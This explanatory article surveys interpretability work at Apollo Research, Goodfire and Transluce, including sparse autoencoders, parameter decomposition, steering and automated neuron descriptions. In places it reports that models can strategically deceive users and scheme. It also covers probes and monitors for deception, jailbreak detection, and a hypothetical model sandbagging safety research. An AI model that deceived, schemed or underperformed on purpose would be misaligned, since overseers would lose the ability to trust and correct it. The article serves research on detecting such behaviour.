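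One objection is that Braun and colleagues judged the SAEs by the model's accuracy, which is close to what they had trained the new ones to preserve. They replied that an explanation of a network ought to account for its performance, so optimising for performance directly is reasonable. They also tried giving the standard SAE twice as much data and, in a separate test, a longer feature list, but neither noticeably helped. The new methods took 2 to 3.5 times as long to train, which would matter more on a large model.

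Apollo's other early method, the Local Interaction Basis, gave mostly negative results. It was meant to find features that both matter to the computation and interact with few others. In its first-year report, Apollo said it had tried to scale the method to large models before it was sure of the results on toy ones. It had also kept its interpretability research private for the first six months because it was concerned that the findings might help others build more capable AI. The lack of outside feedback did more harm than Apollo had expected, but it remained unsure whether the secrecy had been a mistake.

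### Splitting the weights into mechanisms

Even a good list of features does not show how the network computes them. Sharkey gave an example in *41* (Filan, 2025), an episode of a podcast on AI safety research. An SAE may find features for Einstein, Munich and lederhosen that point in similar directions, but it does not explain why they are similar. Sharkey hypothesizes that some later part of the network does the same "German" computation on all three. A researcher would have to look at the weights to find that computation.

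Parameter decomposition splits a network's weights, rather than its activations, into components that each do one job. In January 2025, Apollo published a version called attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD) in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025). APD treats the weights of the whole network as one long list of numbers, θ, and looks for components with shorter descriptions that add up to θ. Each component is a list of the same length and can include weights from any layer. For instance, the knowledge that the sky is blue might be spread across several neurons in several layers and still be a single component.

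The method has three requirements:

- **Faithfulness:** the components add up to the original weights.
- **Minimality:** the network needs as few components as possible for any one input.
- **Simplicity:** each component involves as little computation as possible.

Braun and colleagues first tried APD on the toy model of superposition from Elhage and colleagues. It takes a list of concepts, x, squeezes it into a smaller number of neurons, and then tries to recover the list:

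x̂ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

W is a table of weights, Wᵀ is the same table with rows and columns swapped, b is a list of constants, and ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. The four concepts on three neurons fit this form. Let b be zero and let W be the following table, with every entry divided by √3:

| | French | Legal | Date | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Neuron 2 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
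| Neuron 3 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |

For a French text with no other concept, x is (1, 0, 0, 0). Multiplying by W and then by Wᵀ gives (1, −1/3, −1/3, −1/3), and ReLU turns this into (1, 0, 0, 0), so the network recovers the input exactly.

There are many ways to split W into parts that add up to W. A useful measure of how much a part does is its rank, the number of independent directions in its output. Here are three possible splits:

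| How to split W | Components needed for the French text | Rank of each component |
|---|---|---|
| Keep W whole | 1 | 3 |
| One component for each of the 12 weights | 3 | 1 |
| One component for each column | 1 | 1 |

All three splits are faithful. Keeping W whole is minimal but explains nothing, because the one component is the entire network. Single weights are simple, but it takes three of them to process one concept. Splitting by column satisfies all three requirements. If we keep only the French column and set the other nine weights to zero, the output for the French text is still (1, 0, 0, 0). Each column is the mechanism for one concept, even though every mechanism uses all three neurons.

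In this example we chose the columns ourselves. APD starts with random components and has to find them by training. For each input, it runs the network and estimates how much each component, P, contributed to the output. The estimate is roughly the product of P and the gradient, which measures how much the output would change if each weight changed slightly. APD then keeps the components with the largest contributions and runs the network again with only those. Training lowers three losses:

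L_faithfulness = MSE(θ, Σ P)

L_minimality = D(f(x; θ), f(x; κ))

L_simplicity = Σ |λ|ᵖ

MSE is the average squared difference between the original weights and the sum of all components. In the second loss, κ is the sum of the components that APD kept, f(x; κ) is the network's output with only those components, and D is the distance between that output and the original. The third loss is a substitute for rank, which training cannot lower gradually. It adds up the singular values, λ, of the kept components, each raised to a power p between 0 and 1. A matrix's rank is the number of its nonzero singular values. With p = 0.5, singular values of 1 and 1 give a loss of 2, while √2 and 0, from a matrix of the same overall size, give only about 1.19. Training therefore favors the matrix of lower rank.

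Daniel Filan, the podcast's host, questioned whether these losses would stop APD from learning duplicates. He suggested it might use components 1, 3 and 5 for one input and 2, 4 and 6 for another, even though the network processes both inputs in the same way. Sharkey replied that training averages over many inputs and should favour components that several inputs can share. The faithfulness loss is arguably a better answer, because if two components each contained a complete copy of the same mechanism, the sum of the components would contain it twice and no longer match the original weights.

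APD recovered the known mechanisms, with small errors, in the toy model of superposition and in two other toy networks, one that computed more functions than it had neurons and one that spread its functions over several layers. These were fair first tests because the researchers knew the right answer in advance, but they were much easier than a language model would be. Braun and colleagues acknowledged that APD required a lot of computation and was sensitive to its settings. Sharkey told Filan that a version that worked on larger models might take from three months to three years to develop.

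Decomposing weights is attractive for studying deception because the weights determine what a model will do on inputs that nobody has tried. Sharkey thought that finding the mechanisms behind deception would let researchers make more robust claims about future behaviour than looking only at activations. But APD has a limitation similar to that of behavioural tests, because it decides which weights belong together by running the network on examples. If a model's deceptive mechanism is inactive on all of them, its weights must still appear somewhere in the sum, but nothing in the training separates them from the rest. Sharkey accepted that the result depends on the examples and recommended using as wide a range as possible.

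### Probes for deception

Apollo's other approach, a linear probe for deception, required much less understanding of the network. The probe multiplies each number in an activation by a learned weight, adds up the results, and flags possible deception if the total is above a threshold.

A probe for deception needs labelled examples. Researchers can produce these by setting up a situation in which a model lies, but the probe may then learn to recognise that kind of situation, or the instruction to lie, and miss deception that the model comes up with itself. Apollo was therefore particularly interested in whether simple probes would still work in realistic settings, including those where a model acts as an agent and carries out a task over many steps. The team, which included Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill, tested several methods that use a model's internals to detect different types of deception.

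In December 2024, shortly before the study came out, Apollo Research said the preliminary results suggested that probes could be one layer of defence among several but were "not reliable enough on their own".

Even an accurate probe is hard to rely on alone, partly because of false alarms. For example, a hypothetical probe might catch 90% of deceptive answers and wrongly flag 1% of honest ones, which would be a respectable result. If 100 of a model's million answers were deceptive, the probe would catch 90 of them and raise 9,999 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be real. Raising the threshold would reduce the false alarms but let more deception through. A developer could still use the probe to choose answers for a slower, more careful check, which is close to the role Apollo had in mind.

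### The end of the interpretability programme

Apollo's behavioural work attracted far more attention than its interpretability research. For the UK's AI Safety Summit in 2023, Apollo showed that a language model under pressure could strategically deceive its users. In 2024 it tested OpenAI's o1 model before release and reported that several leading models were capable of scheming, Apollo's term for covertly pursuing goals that developers did not intend. By then, governments and AI companies were paying Apollo for some of its work.

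Apollo was still pursuing interpretability in December 2024, when it said in an update that it wanted to enlarge the team. It argued that most interpretability research followed the same directions as the leading AI companies, and that an outside organization should improve and challenge the methods. Apollo hoped to become that organization and was looking for a large funder. A large donor had already commissioned it to design a funding programme for the field, and Sharkey was preparing a review of the open questions as part of that work. The review, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), appeared in January 2025 and still listed Sharkey, Bushnaq, Goldowsky-Dill and Stefan Heimersheim at Apollo.

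Sharkey had left by 3 June 2025. Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) describes teams for scheming research, monitoring and governance, but does not mention an interpretability team. The programme therefore ended, or shrank until it no longer counted as a team, between January 2025 and May 2026. Given Sharkey's departure, the change most likely began in the first half of 2025.

Apollo does not seem to have explained why it ended its interpretability team. *Our blog*, Apollo Research's index of organizational posts, lists nothing between 13 December 2024 and 26 November 2025, and no post before or after that gap is about the end of the team. Money may have played a part, since Apollo had been looking for a funder for the team's work and already had trouble matching industry salaries. Demand for evaluations was also growing, although Apollo gave that as its reason for becoming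 a company, not for dropping interpretability. Hobbhahn told Wiblin that current models were just capable enough to scheme but not yet good enough to hide it, and that this window for research was closing. A small organization that believed this had a good reason to concentrate on studying scheming directly.

By May 2026 Apollo Research's first priority had become the "Science of Scheming", the study of how training produces hidden goals and whether longer and more demanding training makes them more likely. It ranked evaluations second, arguing that tests of current models cannot show what the next generation will do. Its product team sells Watcher, a tool that monitors AI coding agents and blocks harmful actions. In November 2026 Apollo Research published an account of a four-month pilot in which its evaluators worked inside OpenAI.

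The interpretability researchers did not all go to the same place. Heimersheim, one of the three lead researchers on APD, moved to FAR.AI, according to his AI Alignment Forum profile. It is unclear whether Braun or Bushnaq joined Goodfire. The *About me* page on Braun's website still listed him as lead engineer at Apollo in August 2025, but it may have been out of date.

Sharkey joined Goodfire, where he is a principal investigator, according to MATS's *Lee Sharkey*. He continued his research programme there. His list of posts, *Lee Sharkey*, includes a June 2025 post on stochastic parameter decomposition, a successor to APD, and a May 2026 post on a Goodfire study of language model weights.

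## Goodfire's founding and first products, 2024 and 2025

Goodfire, the company Sharkey joined, sells tools for understanding and changing neural networks. Eric Ho, Dan Balsam and Tom McGrath founded it in San Francisco in June 2024. It was a public benefit corporation by its first funding round that August, while Apollo didn't become one until 2026.

Ho, the chief executive, and Balsam, the chief technology officer, came from RippleMatch, a recruiting startup that Ho founded in 2016 and Balsam joined as its first engineer. Both left in 2023 because they had come to see AI risk as the most important problem to work on, according to a profile by Contrary Research, which belongs to a venture capital firm. That December, Ho argued on LessWrong, a forum for discussing AI risk, that companies could grow much faster than nonprofits and would bring new money into safety work. He also expected that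 startups working on short-term safety problems would later be well placed to work on long-term ones.

McGrath, the chief scientist, had co-founded DeepMind's interpretability team. He left Google in March 2024 and joined South Park Commons, a community for people deciding what to work on next. He wanted to start a company that would make interpretability useful, and South Park Commons later invested in Goodfire.

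### The investors and the commercial thesis

*Goodfire raises $7M seed* (Deng, 2024) announced a $7 million seed round led by Lightspeed Venture Partners, two months after Goodfire was founded. The round was nearly twice as large as Apollo's first two Open Philanthropy grants combined. In April 2025, Menlo Ventures, which had also joined the seed round, led a $50 million Series A.

Anthropic took part in the Series A, which made an AI developer a part-owner of an outside interpretability lab. Goodfire did not disclose the size of Anthropic's share. In Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research* (2025), Dario Amodei said that our understanding of AI systems has to keep pace with their capabilities, and he called mechanistic interpretability "among the best bets" for making them understandable and steerable. Amodei's reasons apply to the field as a whole,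 and Anthropic already had a large interpretability programme of its own.

Goodfire told investors that businesses were building products on models whose mistakes they could not explain. These businesses usually tried to fix the mistakes by rewording prompts by trial and error or paying for more training. Goodfire proposed to show them which features produced a behaviour and let them change those features directly, which Deng compared to brain surgery. It argued that customers would pay to understand, correct and steer their models, and that the same tools would make advanced AI safer. By the Series A, Goodfire was also promising scientific discoveries from models trained on scientific data.

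This only works as a business if the tools do something that prompts, retraining and ordinary classifiers can't do as cheaply.

### How Ember worked

Goodfire launched its main product, Ember, on 23 December 2024. Through Ember, customers' programs could run Meta's open-weight models Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B on Goodfire's servers and read or change the models' features. Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) explains the method used in an earlier demonstration on Llama 3 8B.

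Goodfire began by running a large set of chatbot conversations through the model and recording the activation at layer 19 for every token. It shuffled the recordings so that tokens from the same conversation were not adjacent in training. Features learned from web pages were interesting but did not transfer well to chat. Goodfire suspected that many features that control the style of a reply are active on special formatting tokens, which occur only in chat data.

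It then trained an SAE on the recordings, using the same two-part loss as Cunningham and colleagues. The SAE that Goodfire later released for Llama 3.3 70B works on layer 50 and has an average of 121 features active at once.

Like Cunningham and colleagues, Goodfire used a language model to label the features. It gave Claude texts that activated each feature weakly or strongly and had it write a label. To score a label, Goodfire tested whether a language model could use it to tell a text that activated the feature from one that did not. In a harder version, the model had to pick the right text out of four, and the other three activated features with similar labels. Guessing would succeed 25% of the time.

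These labels describe where a feature is active, which may differ from what it does. Many of the most influential features were active on punctuation and special tokens, and Claude tended to label them as being about those tokens. So the features a customer would most want to change often had poor labels.

In the last step, a customer chose a feature and Ember changed its coefficient while the model ran. An SAE never reconstructs an activation perfectly, so x = x̂ + ε, where ε is the part it misses. Goodfire changed the coefficients from c to c′ and passed this to the next layer:

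x′ = Dec(c′) + ε

Dec is the SAE's decoder. Adding ε back preserves whatever the SAE failed to capture. Customers could search for features by topic or use the Auto Steer function, which chose features and their strengths from a short description of the desired behaviour.

### Steering, and steering too far

In the three-neuron example, an English legal text has the activation (1, −1, −1). Suppose the SAE gives it a legal coefficient of 0.9, a little too low because of the sparsity penalty. Then x̂ is (0.9, −0.9, −0.9) and ε is (0.1, −0.1, −0.1). If a customer raises the French coefficient from 0 to 1, the SAE's second half produces (1.9, 0.1, 0.1), and adding ε gives (2, 0, 0), the activation of a French contract.

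Higher settings cause trouble:

| French coefficient | Activation | French reading | Legal reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, −1, −1) | −1/3 | 1 |
| 1 | (2, 0, 0) | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 2 | (3, 1, 1) | 5/3 | 1/3 |
| 3 | (4, 2, 2) | 8/3 | 0 |

Because the two patterns overlap, each extra unit of French lowers the legal reading by a third. At 3, later layers receive a signal that the text is extremely French and no signal that it is a contract.

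Something similar happened in a real model. In Goodfire's *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B* (2024), the researchers asked Llama about the Andromeda Galaxy while they raised a feature for talking like a pirate:

| Strength | Llama's answer |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | A few pirate expressions |
| 0.5 | The style shifts fully at about this point |
| 0.6 | Pirate speech, with most facts right but the galaxy's size wrong |
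| 1 | Many facts wrong, with nautical units such as knots and far smaller quantities |
| 1.4 | Every factual claim wrong |

Claude rated the answers from 0 to 100 for coherence and pirate style, and it still gave a high score at a steering strength of 1.4 because it was not asked to check the facts. A customer who tuned the strength by that score would have ended up with a model that wrote fluently in pirate style but got astronomy wrong. Goodfire did not know how steering damages the recall of facts. Overlap between features, as in the small example, is one possible cause.

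Other features had little or no effect, although very similar ones worked well. Goodfire guessed that a model may build up one feature over several layers, so that a change at a single layer reaches only part of it. Suppressing a behaviour was also harder than adding one. The SAE often learned several features for nearly the same thing. The sparsity penalty doesn't prevent this, because the penalty is the same for two features at 0.5 as for one at 1. Raising one of these features was usually enough to add a behaviour, but a user often had to turn down several to remove it. This is a problem for safety, where the aim is often to stop a model from doing something.

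Neither of these posts on Llama compares steering with telling the model to talk like a pirate, so the demonstration is weak evidence that anyone would pay for steering. The launch announcement described a more useful application, in which Ember detected signs of a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get a model to break its rules, and strengthened a refusal feature only when it found them. Goodfire claimed that this made the model much more resistant to jailbreaks without reducing its performance or speed, but the only evidence was Goodfire's own test.

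Steering has a clearer advantage when the desired change is hard to describe in words. In May 2025 Goodfire released Paint With Ember, which let users brush a feature onto a chosen part of a picture. Goodfire's *Painting with concepts using diffusion model latents* (2025) describes an SAE with 10,240 features for an image model that divides each picture into 256 patches. Users could paint an open mouth onto a dragon or drag an object across the scene. The features did not always match concepts a person would recognize. No single feature represented a whole cat's head, for example, so Goodfire had to group features into blends. The automatic labels for features that marked positions in the picture were also often misleading.

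### Features in a DNA model

Evo 2, a DNA model from the nonprofit Arc Institute, was trained on 9 trillion base pairs and predicts and generates sequences. Researchers can't give such a model instructions in words. Goodfire pointed out in *Interpreting Evo 2* (2025) that steering through features would give them a kind of control over it that they otherwise lack.

For this project Goodfire used a BatchTopK SAE, which directly limits the number of active features. It processes a batch of B inputs, keeps the k × B largest coefficients and sets the rest to zero. With k = 2 and three inputs, it keeps six coefficients, of which a complicated input might get four and two simpler inputs one each. Goodfire trained it on layer 26 of the 32-layer version of Evo 2, because that layer seemed to have the most interesting biological features. Half the data came from prokaryotes, such as bacteria, and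 half from eukaryotes, the group that includes plants and animals.

The features matched a wide range of biological concepts:

- stretches of DNA that code for proteins
- boundaries between exons, which code for proteins, and the introns between them
- α-helices and β-sheets, two common shapes within folded proteins
- genes for RNA molecules that help to build proteins
- DNA that came from viruses

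The researchers labelled these features differently from Llama's. Mukherjee, who wrote a blog post about the method, calls it concept-first because they started from a known biological concept and looked for a feature that matched it, instead of starting from a feature and working out what it meant.

They checked the matches against existing genome annotations using a version of the F1 score. Suppose a feature is active at 100 places, 90 of which are in annotated genes of some type, so its precision is 90%. If the annotations list 120 such places, it has found 75% of them. The ordinary F1 score is then:

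F1 = 2 × 0.9 × 0.75 / (0.9 + 0.75) ≈ 0.82

Arc Institute's *Evo Mechanistic Interpretability Visualizer* displays features across 100 bacterial genomes and ranks them by how well they match known concepts, and many score very high. In one region of the *E. coli* genome, the researchers compared the helix and sheet features with a protein structure predicted by the AI model AlphaFold 3.

This is better evidence than Claude's labels for Llama, because the annotations existed before the SAE did. But a feature can score well only if biologists have already annotated the concept, so a feature for something unknown to biology would look like a failure. Patrick Hsu, a co-founder of Arc, said in the Series A announcement that Goodfire's tools had extracted "novel biological concepts" from Evo 2, but the announcement gives no example, and the concepts Goodfire listed in February 2025 were all familiar.

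Steering was less advanced. Arc says on its visualizer page that the SAE can control features to generate specific DNA sequences, but Goodfire reported only early signs that this might work and said it was considerably more complex than steering a language model.

The findings about features have held up fairly well. Brixi and colleagues (2026) repeated them in *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, published in *Nature*. A separate study, *Interpreting Genomic Language Models using Sparse Autoencoders*, tested SAEs on Evo 2 against annotations of the human genome. SAE features were more interpretable than raw activations in 42 of 55 evaluations, particularly features from intermediate layers. Goodfire had chosen a fairly late layer, so it may have missed better features.

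### Personal data at Rakuten

Rakuten, a Japanese technology company, provides the best evidence that a business found these methods useful. It wanted to remove names, addresses, phone numbers and emails from messages to its AI agent before they reached outside model providers. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025) reports that Rakuten deployed an SAE-based detector that Goodfire believed to be the first of its kind at any company.

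The detector runs a second model, Llama 3.1 8B, alongside the main one. An SAE turns the second model's activation for each token into coefficients for 32,768 features, and a classifier uses these to label the token as part of a name, an address, a phone number, an email or none of these. For privacy reasons, the researchers trained the classifier only on artificial messages, but it had to work on real ones.

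The detector reached an F1 score of 96%, compared with 51% when the researchers asked Llama 3.1 8B to find the personal data. Goodfire presented this as the benefit of looking inside the model, but the comparison favours the detector, which was trained on labelled examples while the prompted model was not. Goodfire also found the detector 10 times cheaper than GPT-5 Mini and 500 times cheaper than Claude Opus 4.1, with comparable accuracy. These savings come from using a small model, so an ordinary probe on the same model would also provide them.

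The SAE improved performance on real messages. Probes trained directly on the activations lost much more accuracy than SAE probes when they moved from artificial to real data. The researchers also trained a small language model, DeBERTa, for the same task without any interpretability. It did as well as the SAE probe when a detection had to match the exact boundaries of an item, and better when covering half of the item was enough. Goodfire acknowledged that such a model is the better choice in some settings, but argued that a company can add new probes cheaply without disturbing those it already has.

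Most earlier research found no advantage for SAEs over ordinary probes. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared the two on over 100 datasets and found no improvement from SAEs. Some of their early results had favoured SAEs until they tried stronger baselines. In March 2025 the Google DeepMind team that McGrath had helped found also reported negative results and gave SAE research a lower priority.

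Goodfire cited both studies and said its own result had surprised it. It suggested several explanations, including the large difference between artificial and real messages and the amount of text in Japanese, a language Llama 3.1 8B does not officially support. One of its tests fits the second explanation, because the SAE probe did not beat the ordinary one on English data alone. The advantage was probably real for Rakuten, but there is little reason to expect it elsewhere. Goodfire's staff seem to agree, since the notes to a February 2026 interview with two of them, *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab*, list personal data among the things that SAE features sometimes detect less well than raw activations do.

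*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) raises a further problem for Ember by disputing that SAEs find a model's basic units. In its tests on GPT-2, how accurately single SAE features detected known concepts depended on the size of the SAE, in a complicated way that varied between datasets. The whole set of features that Ember offers customers therefore depends partly on how Goodfire trained its SAE.

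### Stochastic parameter decomposition

Parameter decomposition, the method that Sharkey's team had started at Apollo, breaks a model's parameters into components instead of listing features of its activations. In June 2025, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey published an improved version in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*. All three listed Goodfire as their affiliation, so Bushnaq and Braun had moved there too, though they had done most of the work at Apollo.

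Stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD) repairs three faults in the earlier method, APD. One was memory. Every APD component was as large as the whole network, so a hundred components took up a hundred times the network's memory. SPD splits each table of weights, W, into subcomponents of rank one, each the product of two short lists of numbers:

W ≈ Σ U_c V_cᵀ

A 1,000 by 1,000 table contains a million weights, but one subcomponent takes only 2,000 numbers to store. In the three-neuron example, each column of W is already such a subcomponent.

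APD also required researchers to decide in advance how many components each input would use, which nobody knows for a real model. And it chose those components with gradients, which are often a poor guide to what a network needs. SPD replaces both steps. For each input, it predicts the importance, g, of every subcomponent, where 0 means that the network can do without it and 1 means that it cannot. It then tests the prediction by multiplying the subcomponent by a partly random number:

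m = g + (1 − g) × r

Here r is a random number between 0 and 1. If g is 1, m is always 1 and the subcomponent stays as it is. If g is 0, m can be anything from 0 to 1. Training adjusts the subcomponents and the predictions so that the network's output stays the same under these random changes, while a penalty keeps every g as low as possible.

The input for the French text is again (1, 0, 0, 0). Multiplying the legal column by any number from 0 to 1 leaves the output at (1, 0, 0, 0), so the penalty can push that column's g down to 0. If the French column had a g of 0.5, m might be 0.8. The network uses W twice, so its output for French would fall to 0.8², or 0.64, and training would raise g.

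In the toy model of superposition, APD had produced components about 10% too small, while SPD's were within about 3% of the right size. SPD also worked on two toy networks where APD had failed. In a third, where APD had apparently succeeded, APD had split the output weights into 100 mechanisms, but SPD found only one. Bushnaq and colleagues think that SPD is right and that APD went wrong because of the number set in advance. That is plausible, but they had not been sure of the right answer beforehand. If a decomposition can look convincing but be wrong in a network with 50 neurons, researchers will need better checks for large ones.

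Random changes can also miss rare failures. Suppose ten subcomponents look unimportant, but the output breaks when all ten are below half strength. With g at 0 for each, a random test has a 1 in 1,024 chance of hitting that combination. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, therefore search for the most damaging combinations. Parameter decomposition was still far from something Goodfire could sell. They applied this newer method to a complete language model, but it had only four layers and 67 million parameters, about a thousandth as many as Llama 3.3 70B. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026), which proposes a competing method, reports that the results on larger models are uninterpretable and poor for editing.

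### The demand for Ember

When Ember launched, Goodfire named Rakuten, Apollo Research and Haize Labs as early users. Haize Labs, which looks for weaknesses in AI models, was working with Goodfire on safety research. Only Rakuten resembles the ordinary business customer in Goodfire's pitch to investors. In November 2024, more than 200 researchers in 15 countries used Goodfire's tools at a hackathon, which shows interest but not willingness to pay for the tools.

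After Rakuten, most of the named partners worked in science. Goodfire announced a partnership with the materials research company Radical AI in July 2025 and a collaboration on genomic medicine that September. SiliconANGLE (2026) names Prima Mente, a healthcare AI startup, as one of Goodfire's first customers.

Some of Goodfire's marketing makes the demand look larger than it was. The 44 million in the title of *How Rakuten secures reliable AI experiences for 44M+ monthly users* is the number of people in Japan who use any Rakuten service in a month, but the detector screens only messages to Rakuten's AI agent.

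Goodfire does not seem to have published a revenue figure, but its prices give some idea of the scale. Contrary Research lists $1.90 per million tokens for Llama 3.3 70B and a limit of 50,000 tokens a minute for each organization. A customer using the full allowance nonstop for 30 days would use 2.16 billion tokens and pay about $4,100. At that rate, Goodfire would need around 20 such customers to earn $1 million a year. Larger customers may have negotiated other terms, but the public service alone could hardly have justified a $50 million investment.

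The public service no longer exists. In February 2026 Goodfire added a notice to its Llama posts that it had deprecated the SAE demo and the API. By July, according to API Evangelist's *Goodfire*, the company was moving its interpretability tools into a new platform, Silico. Goodfire's *Announcing our SOC 2 Type II Compliance* tells anyone who wants access to Silico to contact the company. Researchers can still use the SAEs behind Ember, because Goodfire released them openly in January 2025. Neuronpedia's *Llama 3.3 70B Instruct SAE* lets people browse the features of the larger SAE, but not run it on new text.

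Goodfire gave no reason for the closure in its notice. It is likely that few developers wanted to adjust features themselves, and that valuable customers wanted Goodfire's researchers to work on their problems with them. Rakuten had bought that kind of help, and Goodfire now describes its platform as a shared environment where its staff and customers work together. Lack of money was not the problem, since the company announced a $150 million Series B the same month as the closure, as Chowdhry reported in *Goodfire* (2026).

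## Transluce and open tools for inspecting models, from 2024

Jacob Steinhardt and Sarah Schwettmann launched the nonprofit Transluce in October 2024, two months before Goodfire launched Ember. That month, Transluce released its own tool for reading and changing the internals of Llama 3.1 8B, and it planned to make the code freely available. Steinhardt runs an AI safety group at UC Berkeley. Schwettmann came from MIT, where she had co-led the work on MAIA, an AI system that proposes and runs its own experiments on single neurons, according to Bau Lab's *Automated Interpretability*.

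Transluce is a 501(c)(3) nonprofit that gives its registered name as Clarity AI Research Inc. Its first tax filing covers 29 May to 31 December 2024. According to figures from that filing on Siviq, a website with data on nonprofits, Transluce had income of $6.9 million, nearly all of it from donations. That is about what Goodfire raised in its seed round the same year. Transluce had seven employees and spent $1.7 million, more than a quarter of it on information technology. It had $5.2 million left at the end of the year, enough for almost two more years at the same rate of spending.

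### The case for open and automated tools

In their founding letter, Steinhardt and Schwettmann argued that tools for understanding AI must be open and scalable. They wanted openness because developers have a conflict of interest when they judge their own models. Transluce therefore planned to publish its tools and use them on open-weight models, where anyone could repeat the analysis, before taking them to AI developers and governments. This would give outsiders a chance to find flaws in a method before a company applied it, even if they could not watch the company do so.

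The founders argued for scalability because existing methods needed too much human labour. A model has hundreds of thousands of neurons or more, and people can send it an almost unlimited variety of prompts. The founders wanted AI systems to do most of the searching and describing.

In *Oversight assistants turning compute into understanding*, Steinhardt (2026) does not think an ordinary chatbot is enough for this. A general model would become superhuman at checking other models only when AI is superhuman in general, which he considers too late. He wants to train specialised models instead. He argues that this should be feasible because many findings are hard to make but easy to check. For example, it may take a long search to find a request that leads a coding assistant to insert malware, but anyone can then send the request and look at the code. If Steinhardt is right, a small nonprofit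 could do leading work on oversight without first building a leading model.

Some of the most worrying behaviour is hard to check even after someone has found it. One commenter gave the example of a model that deliberately does poor work on safety research. Steinhardt replied that he hoped such behaviour would break down into simpler parts that people can verify, and that a good enough assistant could understand how the parts fit together. This is the part of the programme with the least evidence behind it.

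In the discussion of the launch, a commenter raised a different objection, that the public "will Goodhart any metric you hand over to it". Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good one when people start to aim for it. If a test is public, a developer can run it privately, adjust the model and try again until it passes. An evaluator who runs the test as a service at least knows how many attempts the developer made. More attempts make a lucky pass more likely. If an unsafe version of a model has a 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one of 20 such versions passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

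Neither founder seems to have replied to this comment. One possible answer is to publish the method but generate new test cases each time, which some of Transluce's tools can do. But a developer could also train a model against the tool that generates the cases. When another commenter raised that problem in 2026, Steinhardt mostly agreed, and added that he would rather understand which training data causes a behaviour than train the behaviour away.

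### A description for every neuron

The first of Transluce's three launch projects produced a written description of each of the 458,752 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B's MLP layers, which process each token separately. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) also had a human expert describe 100 neurons, which took about 3.6 minutes each. At that pace, describing every neuron would take about 27,500 hours, or nearly 14 years of full-time work.

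OpenAI had automated this task in 2023. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* presents descriptions that GPT-4 wrote for every neuron in GPT-2. Choi and colleagues adapted the method in four steps:

1. They ran Llama on chat conversations and web pages, and collected the passages on which each neuron was most active. Llama's neurons can also output negative numbers, so they made a second collection for the most negative values. One neuron was strongly negative on places in the Pacific Northwest and strongly positive on phrases such as "east coast".
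2. They showed GPT-4o-mini, one of OpenAI's cheaper models, 10 to 20 of these passages with the most active tokens highlighted, and asked what the tokens had in common. They repeated this up to 50 times per neuron with different passages, to get a varied set of candidate descriptions.
3. They scored every candidate on passages that the describing model had not seen.
4. They trained GPT-4o-mini further on the best candidates for 2,000 neurons, and then used the improved version to write 25 candidates for each neuron in the model. The database contains the best of these.

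A second model, called the simulator, uses each description to predict a number from 0 to 10 for every token. As in Cunningham and colleagues' test of SAE features, the score is the correlation between these predictions, p, and the real activations, a:

r = Σ(p − p̄)(a − ā) / √(Σ(p − p̄)² × Σ(a − ā)²)

Here p̄ and ā are the averages. A score of 1 means that the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the neuron, and 0 means that they are no help. Suppose a neuron responds to deadlines. A precise description and a vague one might lead to these predictions:

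| | Submissions | are | due | September | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 0 | 0 | 8 | 4 | |
| Predicted from "due dates" | 0 | 0 | 10 | 2 | 0.95 |
| Predicted from "formal writing" | 5 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 0.17 |

The real scores varied just as widely. For one neuron, the description "specific terms related to technical information or official documentation" scored 0.01, while a list of word fragments containing "ab" scored 0.86. Writing many candidate descriptions and keeping the best therefore helped, although each additional candidate helped less than the one before.

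For the 100 neurons that the human expert described, the automatic descriptions scored 0.61 on average and the expert's scored 0.55. The expert was one of the researchers and could see the scores while revising, but wrote only about three descriptions per neuron, compared with 25 automatic ones. The simulator had also been trained on machine-written descriptions, which might have favoured the automatic ones. Choi and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with a general model as the simulator, and the automatic descriptions still scored higher, 0.38 to 0.34. These results suggest that the automatic descriptions are about as good as one person's quick attempts. The whole database cost about $21,000, or less than five cents per neuron.

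A high score does not guarantee that a description makes sense to people, because training can reward wording that happens to suit the simulator. Steinhardt later said this was "probably happening", but that the higher-scoring descriptions did look better when his team checked some by hand. The neuron was also very active on most of the test passages, so a description may not fit its weaker activity.

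Steinhardt cites this project as direct evidence that a small specialist model can beat GPT-4, a much larger general model. The evidence is weaker than that because Choi and colleagues compared their small model, a version of Llama 3.1 8B, with GPT-4o-mini, and the small model had learned from the best descriptions that GPT-4o-mini produced.

### Monitor and the number 9.11

Choi and colleagues described individual neurons, although many researchers had turned to sparse autoencoders because single neurons respond to mixtures of concepts. Choi's team found neurons useful enough in practice, and didn't have to train a sparse autoencoder. Neel Nanda later credited Transluce with arguing that researchers can trace a model's computations through its neurons without more complex tools.

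Monitor, the second launch project, used these descriptions. A user enters a prompt, reads Llama's answer, and sees descriptions of the neurons that were most active or had the most influence on it. A language model groups the neurons by their descriptions and flags groups that look out of place. The user can then suppress or strengthen a whole group by naming a concept.

In the best-known example, Llama, like many other models of the time, wrongly answered that 9.11 is larger than 9.8. Monitor showed activity in neurons whose descriptions referred to the September 11 attacks and to Bible verses. This may explain the mistake, because 9.11 comes after 9.8 when the numbers are read as dates or as chapter and verse. When the researchers switched those neurons off, Llama answered correctly.

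A user who commented on the launch found a similar case, in which Llama answered that "berry" has no r's. Monitor highlighted neurons for currency and Indian cities, perhaps because "Rs" is an abbreviation for rupees. Suppressing those neurons led Llama to give the correct count of two.

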